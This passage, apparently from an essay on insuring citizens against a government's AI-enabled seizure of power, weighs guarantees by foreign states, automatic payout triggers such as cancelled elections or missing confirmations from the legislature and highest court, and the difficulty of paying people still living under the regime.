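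Several foreign states could instead promise to pay part of the loss. This would bring in money from outside the country and avoid relying on one government to admit that a seizure of power had happened. Suppose five states guaranteed the payments and any three could certify the event. If each state had an 80 per cent chance of certifying a seizure, independently of the others, the chance of at least three doing so would be 94 per cent. If each had a 40 per cent chance, it would fall to 32 per cent.

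The lower figure may be closer to the truth if the regime controlled a powerful country with the most advanced AI. The guarantors would all fear the same retaliation, so they might all stay silent. They would also have little hope of recovering their money, and might refuse to join unless they could inspect how the insured government used AI. A government planning to abuse AI would be unlikely to agree to inspections.

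An automatic trigger would put less pressure on the guarantors. As in some designs for catastrophe bonds, trustees could release the money after a listed event, such as a cancelled election. The terms could also require them to pay unless the legislature and the highest court both confirmed each year that elections had taken place on time and that judges remained in office. If a regime closed either body, the missing confirmation would trigger the payment. The regime might still force both bodies to sign, and an ordinary political deadlock could release the money by mistake.

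Finally, the trustees would have to get the money to people living under the regime, which could confiscate it or punish them for applying. Exiles could collect most easily. Everyone else might have to wait until the regime fell, so the trustees would need to reserve part of the fund for them.
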